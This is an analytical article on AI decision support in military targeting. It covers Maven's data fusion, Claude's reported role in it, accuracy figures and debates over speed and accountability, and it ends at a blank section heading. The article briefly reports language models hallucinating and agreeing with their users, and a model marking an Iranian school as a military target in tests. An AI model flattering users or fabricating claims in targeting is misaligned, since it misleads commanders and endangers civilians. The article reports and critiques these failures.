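# AI decision support in military command and accountability for the decisions it shapes

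## What AI decision support is and where it enters command

Armed forces use AI decision support systems, software that processes data and gives commanders and their staffs analyses, predictions or recommendations to help them decide what to do. Such a system may combine satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture of a battlefield, and may also propose which targets to attack and with which weapon. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that Palantir built and the US military uses across its commands. A person still approves each attack, but much of the dispute about these systems concerns how meaningful that approval is and who is accountable if the attack goes wrong.

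### Commanders, staffs and the targeting process

A commander is the officer who has the authority to give a force its orders and who answers for what it does. Above the smallest units, no commander can gather and weigh all the relevant information alone, so a staff does most of that work. In a US joint headquarters, which directs land, sea and air forces together, the staff works in numbered directorates: J-2 handles intelligence, J-3 operations, J-4 supply and J-5 longer-range plans. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when a force may fire. The staff prepares options, and the commander picks one or delegates the choice to a subordinate.

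The targeting process, which the US military also calls the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to approving, attacking and assessing it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine manual, divides it into six phases that may overlap. Suppose the possible target is a warehouse that analysts suspect holds ammunition.

In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target matter most, what counts as adequate identification, and who may approve what.

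Target development comes next, and it involves the most people. Intelligence analysts work out how the enemy's supply system functions and how much the warehouse contributes to it. Imagery specialists study satellite and drone pictures of the site. Targeteers, who are specially trained to analyse targets, open an electronic folder on the warehouse and add intelligence to it until there is enough to support an attack operationally and legally. A certified analyst measures the exact aim point in three dimensions.

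This phase includes two checks. Target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind the proposal; the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it as drawing on the national intelligence agencies to verify the analysis. In validation, a board usually decides whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional. They advise against vetting every target, saying this would strain the agencies and take effort away from high-risk cases, and they add that the agencies' answers do not restrict a commander's authority to attack. The proposal to attack the warehouse may therefore reach the commander without any outside agency having checked what the building is.

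In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers calculate which munitions, and how many, would have the desired effect, and trained staff estimate the harm to civilians and civilian buildings nearby. The commander then receives a prioritised list of targets and approves, rejects or amends it, after which planners assign aircraft or launchers and issue orders. In the fifth phase, the unit carrying out the attack plans its mission, and the aircrew or launch crew executes it. Under Air Force doctrine, commanders, planners and intelligence specialists in that unit are responsible for the validity of the target information they receive, and they should check items such as coordinates and fuse settings one by one when direct electronic transfer is impossible or fails. This suggests that a working data link removes one occasion for a human to check the data. The last phase is an assessment of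 what the attack did and whether to repeat it.

When a target turns up too late for this cycle, the staff runs a compressed sequence, usually within the current 24 hours: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The fourth step, target, includes validation, legal review, the collateral damage estimate, the choice of weapon and the decision itself. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may have less detail about such a target before attacking it. Allied practice differs in places. For example, NATO doctrine defines "target" more broadly than US doctrine, and the United States has reserved the right to follow its own manual in coalition operations.

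Software can enter at nearly every one of these points. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, uses a hypothetical example to show how a single system might cover most of them. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts about troop movements, and it returns a ranked list of targets with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for strike options. New intelligence then shows the target preparing to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in the area. The revised plan relies on a munition with a larger blast radius, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the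 target escapes. Under the doctrine, analysts, targeteers and weaponeers do this work in turn, and each can notice a mistake by the one before. In the example, the work reaches the commander's circle as the output of one program.

### What counts as decision support, and a hard case

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes decision support systems as computerised tools that help humans make complex decisions by presenting relevant information or proposing options. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Both can use the same component. A program that recognises tanks in video may mark them on an analyst's screen or steer a munition into them. The two uses differ in whether a person makes a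 decision between the recognition and the use of force.

A sensor only produces measurements, such as the bearing and distance of an object detected by radar. An ordinary database stores records and returns those a user requests. The boundary with decision support is slightly blurred, because Holland Michel also counts mapping tools that mainly display information as decision support. A workable test is whether the software adds a judgment that nobody entered. For the same building, for example, a database might return "warehouse, two storeys", while a decision support system might return "probable ammunition store, 85 per cent".

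If an officer receives a ranked list of targets every hour and always approves the first entry, the system is still only supporting a decision under the definitions above, because nothing fires until the officer acts, and the officer could refuse. Holland Michel also takes this view, writing that even when a person does exactly what the system proposes, "it is still a decision".

One obvious objection is that a relay switch could replace the officer and the same buildings would burn. This is a serious point, but it concerns the officer's conduct more than the type of machine, and that conduct is hard to judge from the record. An officer who studied every folder and found the top entry sound each time leaves the same log of approvals as one who never opened a folder. Nobody can tell from the log how each would have handled a bad entry unless one came up. Neither officer can approve a better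 target that the software left off the list.

The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons works for classifying machines, but we can infer very little from it about how much judgment a human exercised. Rules still depend on the label. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support. The word "support" may also mislead. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it implies a benefit to the human role, when some uses appear to diminish that role.

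### Data-centric operations

Armies, navies and air forces have traditionally bought their own systems, which often could not exchange data. An artillery battery that needed a track from a ship's radar might have to get it by radio or from someone retyping the coordinates. Data-centric operations are organised around sharing and combining data from all units and sensors, instead of around separate systems for each service. The American term for the command side of this idea is joint all-domain command and control. Some officers have compared the network they want to a navigation app that gathers reports from every driver and gives each one a route.

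Armed forces want to pool data partly because a unit can then attack what another unit's sensor has found. They also want to save time. The U.S. Air Force gives the modest example that it may take less time to send a drone or satellite to look at something if the people who choose targets and the people who direct reconnaissance work from the same database. Pooling data also has a legal attraction, because it makes more sources available and the ICRC notes that the law of war calls for decisions based on an assessment of information from all available sources.

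Pooling data from every sensor on one network also creates the demand for decision support, because no staff can read it all and software has to select what they see. The network is also a weakness. According to Air Force doctrine, adversaries are likely to keep some ability to cut or degrade communications, so officers at every level should be able to make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. This may be hard for a force that has learned to work from the shared picture.

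### Uses beyond targeting

Decision support also serves staff work outside targeting, which is most of what staffs do. Logistics staff can use it to allocate trucks, fuel and spare parts, and planners can use it to compare routes or simulate how an enemy might respond to a proposed move. The ICRC also lists decisions about whom to detain and for how long among its uses.

Intelligence staff perhaps have the greatest need for AI decision support, because modern sensors collect so much data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings, and language models search text for people, places and intentions. According to Palantir, users can set alert rules and ask the system questions in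 plain English. Wood and colleagues write that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny, so such descriptions are best read as claims about a product.

Targeting still dominates the debate, understandably. Targeting errors kill people irreversibly, the law of war attaches specific duties to attacks, and the reports that drew public attention came from the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Even the use of AI decision support in targeting drew attention late. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that years of diplomacy about autonomous weapons overshadowed other military uses of AI that may matter more.

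The focus on targeting hides how other tools feed into attacks. Holland Michel gives the example of a planning tool that sends a weapon with heavy fragmentation to a place near civilians but plays no part in the later decision to fire. A map that shows a civilian building in the wrong place would likewise distort every calculation that relies on it. Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one kind of system often does not hold for another, so critics should say which system they mean. Both points seem right. A supply forecast and a target list should have different rules, but somebody still has to trace how one affects the other.

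### From decision trees to Project Maven

Decision support predates the current wave of AI. Wood and colleagues date it to the 1970s, when programmers built elaborate decision trees and gradually added expert knowledge to them. Such rule-based programs always give the same output for the same input. For example, a program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. These programs worked poorly for complex problems, and by the 1980s developers were finding that a system with too many rules became impossible to maintain.

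By 2008, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was seeking bids for a more ambitious design called Deep Green. An army commander would still draw up the plan, sketching it on a screen. A simulator named Blitzkrieg would generate ways the plan might unfold. A component named Crystal Ball would assess how likely and useful these futures were, update them with reports from the field and present the best choices to the commander.

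Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017, began with the narrower job of recognising objects in drone video. It relied on machine learning, in which a model derives its own rules from labelled examples. Such a model can handle images that no programmer could write rules for, but users find its behaviour harder to predict or explain. The Maven Smart System grew out of this project.

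Other forces also moved toward using AI. China's government wrote in its July 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, but this expectation does not prove that it had a working system. Israel's military said it had used AI to help find targets during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. In March 2022 the company Clearview AI offered Ukraine its facial recognition service. Wood and colleagues note that the service's overall reliability remains unclear. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025.

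### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "responsibility," "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably when they ask who answers for a decision. This confusion does harm because the person responsible may not be the one who is accountable or liable. Responsibility means having a task, and also deserving blame or credit for how one carried it out. Accountability means being required to explain a decision to someone with the power to judge it and impose consequences. Liability means being legally exposed to a penalty or a duty to pay.

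A sergeant is assigned to check the brakes on his company's trucks. He skips a check, and a truck fails to stop at a junction outside the base and wrecks a civilian's car. The sergeant is responsible because he failed to do his assigned task. His company commander is accountable, which means her superior can demand to know why nobody noticed the missed check and can remove her from her post if the answer is poor, though she never touched the truck. The state may be liable to pay the car's owner, and the sergeant may be liable to a disciplinary penalty.

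Suppose instead that the sergeant relied on maintenance software that had marked the truck as fit. The task is still his, but whether he deserves blame now depends on what he knew about the software, who told him to trust it, and whether he had time to check the brakes himself. The ICRC holds that responsibility and accountability for legal judgments in war stay with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a computer program. It also concedes that how these systems work and how people use them may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility.

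## How many data sources become one recommendation

Data fusion means combining several data sources into one estimate of what is present and where it is. A radar may give a vehicle's position and speed but not its type, while a photograph may show its type but not where it went afterwards. Combining the two can establish both the vehicle's type and its movements. People who use a fusion system mostly work with an aggregated output, which is the score, label, list, map or summary that the software produces from many sources. To judge that output, they would need to know what data went into it and what information was lost in processing.

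### Maven's origin and design

Project Maven started with drone video because the US military had far more of it than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. It also cites a 2022 statement by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

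Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, also could not get reliable information about roadside bombs, the main cause of American casualties in those wars, because he was working from analogue records. Katrina Manson, a reporter whose book *Project Maven* tells the programme's history, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the people who run operations. Cukor has said that before these tools, staffs spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are an advocate's estimate, but gathering data was a real problem.

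Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is still the wider programme and includes the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System takes in the output of those models along with many other feeds and shows the result on one map.

Reports differ on how many feeds there are. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a figure of more than 150, which it attributes to Palantir's public demonstrations. CSIS cites Manson's figure of 179 for the feeds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The two figures need not conflict, since different commands connect different feeds. Neither is a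 good measure of the quality of the combined information, because a "source" could be a satellite network or a single spreadsheet.

### One vehicle through the system

Suppose a truck that may be a mobile missile launcher stops beside a road in a war zone, and a drone films it at 9.10 in the morning. At 6.40 a radar satellite had recorded a vehicle of similar length four kilometres to the north, and an analyst studying the image wrote that the vehicle could equally be a crane truck. During the night a listening post had picked up a short radio transmission from the area. This invented case follows how fusion systems generally work and adds what is known about Maven, because public descriptions of Maven cover its screen much better than the steps behind it.

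The first step, ingestion, converts raw data from each sensor's format into records in one common format, each with a place, a time and a source. Before Maven, according to CSIS, analysts might consult several disconnected systems and even carry printouts from terminals in different locations. The conversion leaves out anything the common format has no field for. If the record has a field for vehicle type but none for the sentence in which the analyst expressed doubt, the software enters "possible launcher" and leaves the sentence in an attached document. If the format has only one time field, it may hold the time the record arrived instead of the time the satellite passed over.

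An object detection model takes an image or a video frame and draws a box around each object it recognises, with a label and a score. Here the model gives "missile launcher" 0.61 and "crane truck" 0.34, and the screen shows only the first. The model also does not mark anything it has no label for, and the software hides detections that score below a threshold someone has chosen. In Maven, a yellow box marks a possible target and, according to Tom's Hardware, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts are supposed to review these labels. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's account of an artillery targeter who accepted one suggestion after another with little information about why the machine had flagged them.

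The software must then work out which detections, from different times and sensors, belong to the same object. It combines them into a track, which gives one object's path, position and speed. A common method is to predict where the object should be by now and attach any new detection that falls close enough to the prediction. A truck can easily drive four kilometres in two and a half hours, so the software joins the radar detection to the drone's, although many other trucks could have made the same drive. The map then shows one icon with a line behind it. It doesn't show that there may have been two vehicles, or that nobody was watching during the long gap between the detections.

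Next the software compares the track and its features with a database of known enemy equipment and sites, and links the track to an existing entry. Here the best match is an enemy brigade's launcher, last reported in the district three weeks ago. The truck inherits everything in that entry, including the brigade's name. The software discards weaker matches, along with the possibility that the truck matches nothing on file. Unless the display gives a date, the three-week-old report looks as recent as this morning's video. The age of an entry matters even more for buildings, which can change use but look the same from above. A system can guard against outdated entries by keeping provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, how old it is and what was done to it.

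Classification uses more data than detection. The detector labelled what one image looked like, while the classifier uses the image score, the track, the database link and the radio transmission to estimate what the object is and whose side it is on. The output might be "enemy missile launcher, high confidence". This label omits any disagreement between the sources, so it could be the same whether every source agreed or one analyst objected. It also omits the possibility that the radio transmission came from someone else.

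The software then ranks all the classified objects according to the commander's priorities. If the commander has put missile launchers first, the truck will rise towards the top because of its label. An uncertain identification of a launcher can therefore rank above a firm identification of a supply truck. The commander may never see the entries near the bottom or the reasons for the order. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees.

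The software then pairs the target with a weapon. It uses the target and the position, munitions and fuel of friendly units to list ways to strike. CSIS found that in the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, a user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Doubt about whether the truck is a launcher or a crane doesn't affect this calculation, because the aircraft's distance from it is the same either way. The list will include sending the drone back for a closer look only if the designers made that an option.

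Finally, a language model writes a summary from the records and any attached reports. It might state that a probable missile launcher of the enemy brigade moved south overnight, is now stationary near the road, and could be reached by two aircraft within twelve minutes. Every part of this has some support, but "moved south overnight" depends on the guess that joined two detections, and the brigade's name comes from the old database entry. The summary also leaves out the possibility that the vehicle is a crane truck.

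The commander sees this paragraph, an icon on a map, a place on a list and a choice of weapons. The system may still hold everything that was left out. CSIS says Maven's interface makes it easy to move from one kind of sensor data to another, so an officer with a few minutes to spare might well find the analyst's note, but only if they suspected there was something to look for.

### How a language model differs from a detector

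A detector gives each object it finds a label from a fixed list and a score. An officer can use the score to filter out low-scoring detections, though it is not necessarily the probability that the label is right. Engineers can test the detector by running it on thousands of images that people have already labelled and counting the misses and false alarms. An officer can check a single result by looking at the boxed part of the image.

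A language model has no such list. It produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on what is likely to follow from its instructions, the documents it has received and the text so far. This makes it far more flexible. Sean Batir is a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps. According to CSIS, he told Manson that language models could take in thousands of detections, identify patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

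These jobs are harder to test than detection. An engineer can count the trucks in a picture, but nobody may ever learn whether a brigade intended to withdraw. A paragraph also has no built-in confidence score. The model can write a percentage if an officer asks for one, but somebody would have to test separately whether such percentages are reliable. The model may also write something that none of the sources supports, which is known as hallucination. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the US military knows about this problem and about these models' tendency to agree with their users, but does not yet have sufficient fixes for either.

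Summarising and reasoning also carry different risks, though the sentences they produce look the same on the page. An officer can check a summary against the documents it came from. If the model infers that the truck's crew is preparing to fire, that claim appears in none of the documents, and the officer can check it only against other evidence.

Language models might, however, recover some of the information that the earlier steps lose. A model can read the analyst's sentence about the crane truck, which a detector cannot use and a database field cannot hold. A designer could also instruct the model to report dissent in every summary and link each sentence to a dated source, though I would not assume that anyone has done this.

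Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists tools for analysing documents users upload and for building assistants on an organisation's own data. Pentagon officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At that volume, staff could check only a small sample of the summaries against the originals.

### Claude's reported role

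Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. According to CSIS, Claude ran Maven's language functions from then until the time of its analysis. Manson told Hendrix that US forces used both computer vision and Claude through Maven in the war with Iran that began in early 2026. She said Central Command had confirmed using "a variety of AI tools" there but had not named Maven. War on the Rocks says Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. None of these accounts distinguishes Claude's suggestions from those of the detectors and ranking software used with it.

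Maven has since stopped using Claude, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on its use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael was a party to the dispute, and he offered no figures on accuracy. Because the model has changed, earlier tests no longer show how reliable the summaries are, even though the screen around them may look the same.

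### What the target figures count

The most quoted figure for Maven's speed is a rise from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. GZERO Media, citing Manson, says the system "could process" the lower number before it had language models and the higher number with them. CSIS traces a matching claim to an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, who said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The two reports probably share one origin, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

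GZERO Media does not define "process". It could mean that the software put a candidate on a list or that staff took the candidate all the way to approval, which takes far more work. It almost certainly does not mean a strike, so the figure of 5,000 is best read as a claim about capacity. Reported strike rates are much lower. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Terrill reports an official figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about 500 a day.

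Even the strike figures do not show how much Maven contributed. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the war's first 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Manson told Hendrix that this pace "doesn't have to be because of AI". The pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

Tom's Hardware gives another number, 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and attributes it to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth as director of the NGA in March 2026. The attribution is doubtful because Whitworth had left that post the previous November. A recommendation is also a different unit from a processed target.

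### From experiment to official programme

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget. According to a Reuters report on his memo, carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), the change was due by the end of the fiscal year in September. Oversight was to move within 30 days from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and the Army would handle future contracts with Palantir.

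The move to the new office appears to have happened, since CSIS refers to it as complete. It is less clear whether Maven became a programme of record on time. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change only as something Feinberg had ordered, and Terrill's October report on the Marine Corps does not mention it. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) adds to the confusion by quoting a Palantir statement that the NGA's part of Project Maven had already become a programme of record in 2023.

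Maven's new status as a programme of record affects the people who read its outputs. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it did not have that status, and she thought it had grown so quickly because it had so little structure. A former senior defence official was concerned that the new status could turn a platform for sharing information into one for commanding forces, which the official called "two fundamentally different things".

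Maven had spread widely before any of this was settled. Harper reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September that it had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. In August 2025, a U.S. Marine Corps statement said a new contract gave all Marines access to Maven, but according to Terrill, that licence covered only specific commands, and access across the whole service came with an agreement of 1 October 2026. The Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so the platform now collects some of the reports it later combines.

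### NATO's version and Ukraine's Delta

NATO's version of Maven serves Allied Command Operations, which commands the alliance's military operations. NATO depends on its members for most of its intelligence, and a member may share a conclusion while withholding how it was obtained, so a NATO officer may receive a report whose source was deliberately removed. According to CSIS, the American platform includes a portal that helps staff apply the rules on releasing intelligence to foreign partners, with a language model to search the policies.

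Ukrainian volunteers and the defence ministry developed Delta closer to the front. It is a shared digital map that soldiers can open on a laptop, tablet or phone, and it combines drone video and satellite images with reports that soldiers enter themselves. Some entries come from a person who has just seen the object, which helps with the problem of old data, although a soldier under fire can mistake one vehicle for another. Ukrainian forces also received target coordinates from Maven in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. A gunner who receives only coordinates cannot check the steps that produced them.

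## Whether faster decisions are better decisions

Armed forces buy systems like Maven largely to gain decision advantage, based on the claim that the side that understands a situation and decides sooner will win. Soldiers often describe command as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. If one headquarters completes the loop twice while its enemy completes it once, the enemy's orders will tend to fit a situation that has already passed.

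Many governments hold some version of the view that faster decisions are better. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects official and semi-official statements about it. Japan's defence plan aims to speed up decisions with AI by 2027. An Australian study expects adversaries who adopt AI to decide in far less time. The Pentagon promises its leaders "better decisions faster", although a headquarters can speed up its decisions and make worse ones.

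Faster decisions are better only if three things are true. The time staff take must be what limits the force, rather than a shortage of missiles or good information. The combined data must be at least as accurate as the data staff used before. And staff must use the time saved to think about each decision, though they could just as easily use it to make more decisions.

### The case for speed

The best-documented evidence comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. In 2020 its commander, Michael Kurilla, told it to become "the Army's first AI-enabled corps", according to MeriTalk (2024), and the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Brigadier General John Cogbill said the original aim was to run AI on surveillance data from a wide area, pick out possible targets and send them digitally to a unit that could shoot. *Building the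 Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how soldiers and technology companies used these exercises to develop the Maven Smart System.

CSET found that roughly 20 people in the corps could target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. That cell used about 2,000 more people. CSET's report, quoted by the defence news site C4ISRNET, describes targeting without Maven as "manual and riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". Someone who retypes a coordinate can get it wrong, so a digital link can both save time and prevent mistakes. Kurilla later brought the same approach to US Central Command.

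In some older cases, a quicker method was also a better one. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometrical rule, nicknamed the Tizzy angle, to direct fighters towards German bombers. It cut several minutes from the calculation and raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. Bombers moved several miles in a minute or two, so a course that took too long to calculate was wrong by the time it was ready. The controllers also found out within the hour whether the fighters had met the bombers, feedback that people who select buildings from satellite images seldom get.

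Proponents also argue that better identification spares civilians. An artillery officer who knows only that a launcher is somewhere on a farm may shell the whole farm, while one who has its current position can use a single small munition. If the launcher drives into a village while the staff wait for approval, the delay has put people in danger. An officer who can call up new video in seconds may see children in the yard and hold fire. Palantir has made the claim in general terms, telling reporters that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". These benefits are plausible, but they depend on officers using the information to narrow or cancel attacks, and the same information would let them attack more often.

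The Army still uses the language of decision advantage. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article about a 2026 V Corps exercise from the US military's news service, DVIDS, says AI turns a flood of data into "decision dominance". It describes Maven as a digital spotter that works at a scale and speed beyond human ability.

The result from the XVIII Airborne Corps is impressive, but it measures labour, and a staff can produce targets efficiently and still misidentify them. The result also comes from a headquarters that had helped build the system. The comparison is with the Iraq war, so some of the saving is probably due to two decades of ordinary progress in computers and networks, and the rest to AI. The saving is still real, and an army that can free most of 2,000 people from copying data between screens should want to do so.

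### When time is what a force lacks

Katrina Manson said in an interview that techyes reposted that, before Maven, the US military sometimes analysed as little as 4 per cent of its drone video. Speed was the constraint on that task, and adding staff could not easily have fixed it.

It is less clear that commanders were short of time to decide. That depends on how much harm waiting would do and how much information it would bring. When a missile is on its way to a base, waiting leads to deaths and brings almost no new information. When a suspected ammunition store has stood in the same place for three weeks, waiting another day usually does little harm, and it may bring a second image or an answer from an agency that knows the building. A mobile launcher falls between the two. A system that shortens every decision by the same amount helps a great deal with the missile but hardly at all with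 the ammunition store, where it may do harm if staff come to treat the faster pace as normal.

Manson traces the emphasis on speed to planning for a possible conflict with China, in which officials thought war would eventually move faster than humans could think. That forecast is about a war that has not happened, and it tends to fulfil itself because each side hurries when it expects the other to. If both sides halve the time they take, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to notice a mistake.

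### What the accuracy tests measured

Maven's first generation of detection models was accurate less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to Manson's book. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept that cites the book.

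By 2024 the models had improved. Press reports that year said Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data.

Software that is less accurate than human analysts on each image can still find many more real targets, because it can watch all of the video and they cannot. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles appear at random across a day's video, and suppose the percentages mean the share of vehicles found. Analysts who get through 4 per cent of the video will find three or four vehicles, while the software will find about 60.

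The press figures do not show how many ordinary vehicles the software would mark as military ones. Missing a tank and labelling a farm truck as a tank both lower an accuracy score, but only the second error puts a civilian on a target list. The figures also compare the software with the analyst, but a headquarters would need to know how well analysts do with and without the software.

These figures are historical, and no comparable ones for today's Maven appear to be public. Newer tests cover general-purpose models. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals asked such models to find military targets in satellite photographs that included an Iranian primary school. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of trials when researchers presented the images as real. Vals did not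 assess accuracy in real targeting, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

Probasco and her co-authors explain that a model that scores well in one place may fail in another where conditions differ, because it learned from a particular set of images. For example, a model that has learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily spot them in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators do not always notice the decline. War makes the problem worse because an enemy chooses where to fight and may disguise its equipment to look like something the model has never seen.

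### Prediction and advice

Some proposals would also have AI predict what an enemy will do and whether a plan will work. Probasco and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting. Meteorologists have well-understood physical laws and enormous amounts of precise data, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. No such laws exist for an enemy commander's behavior, and there is far less data because wars are rare and each side hides information from the other.

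Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. A person who tosses a fair coin thousands of times can become very sure that it lands heads half the time, but still cannot predict the next toss. An enemy choosing between two roads is even harder to predict, because he may change his choice once he guesses what his opponent expects. A Russian statement in the same collection expresses hope for AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", but this hope is mistaken in principle.

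Research cited by Probasco and colleagues found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics, such as calculations of a missile's impact point. Commanders used the others anyway, as aids to thinking. Language models have the same problem and add a new one, because a single product may identify units, analyse intelligence, suggest plans and send commands to a drone. It is hard to test all those tasks together, and a conversational interface encourages users to ask for things nobody has tested. Probasco and colleagues object to this lack of boundaries, but think language models could have a place in decision support if developers limited them to a defined set of tasks.

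The premise that combined data are more accurate holds best for questions about where things are and is weaker for questions about what people intend. A faster answer about intent may only lead a commander to act on a guess sooner.

### A correct detection at Barisha

Even correct information about where things are can lead to a bad attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Maven's part in the strike became public only this year, with Manson's book. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and had most of their surveillance trained on it. About 300 metres away, Barakat, a farm worker, was going home with two friends after a day at an olive press.

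Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The article does not say that the software labelled it as hostile. People seem to have made that judgment, during a raid in which a vehicle could have been bringing fighters and waiting could have led to American deaths. A test of detection accuracy would therefore count Barisha as a success. But the detection may have made things worse for civilians, because the three men might have driven home if the software had missed the vehicle, as the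 observers did. One strike cannot show how often this happens, or how often the same software has revealed a real threat in time.

### Where the saved time goes

A headquarters that spends less time gathering data can use the time saved to weigh the data, as proponents often assume it will, or to process more targets. It can also cut staff and keep the same pace.

The published goals lean towards processing more decisions. According to the CSET report, the XVIII Airborne Corps ultimately aims to help a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", or one every 3.6 seconds. Many of these would be minor, and staff would share them, but the target is not designed to give people longer to think. The corps's best-known result is a reduction in staff. If 20 people do the work of 2,000 and also take on more work, each decision gets less human attention than before, though perhaps more than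 20 people could give it without software.

CSET has warned elsewhere that a false idea of what AI can do may lead organisations into "hasty or under-resourced decision-making". Something similar may be happening in the part of the Pentagon that works to prevent civilian deaths. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the department had cut key staff in this field, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The department may have had other reasons for the cuts, but the people who lost their jobs were among those best placed to use any time saved by faster targeting.

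This premise is the weakest of the three because it depends on what commanders and budget officials choose to do after the software arrives. A commander could require staff to spend a fixed part of the saved time looking for evidence against striking each target. Without such a rule, there is little reason to expect staff to use the time that way.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

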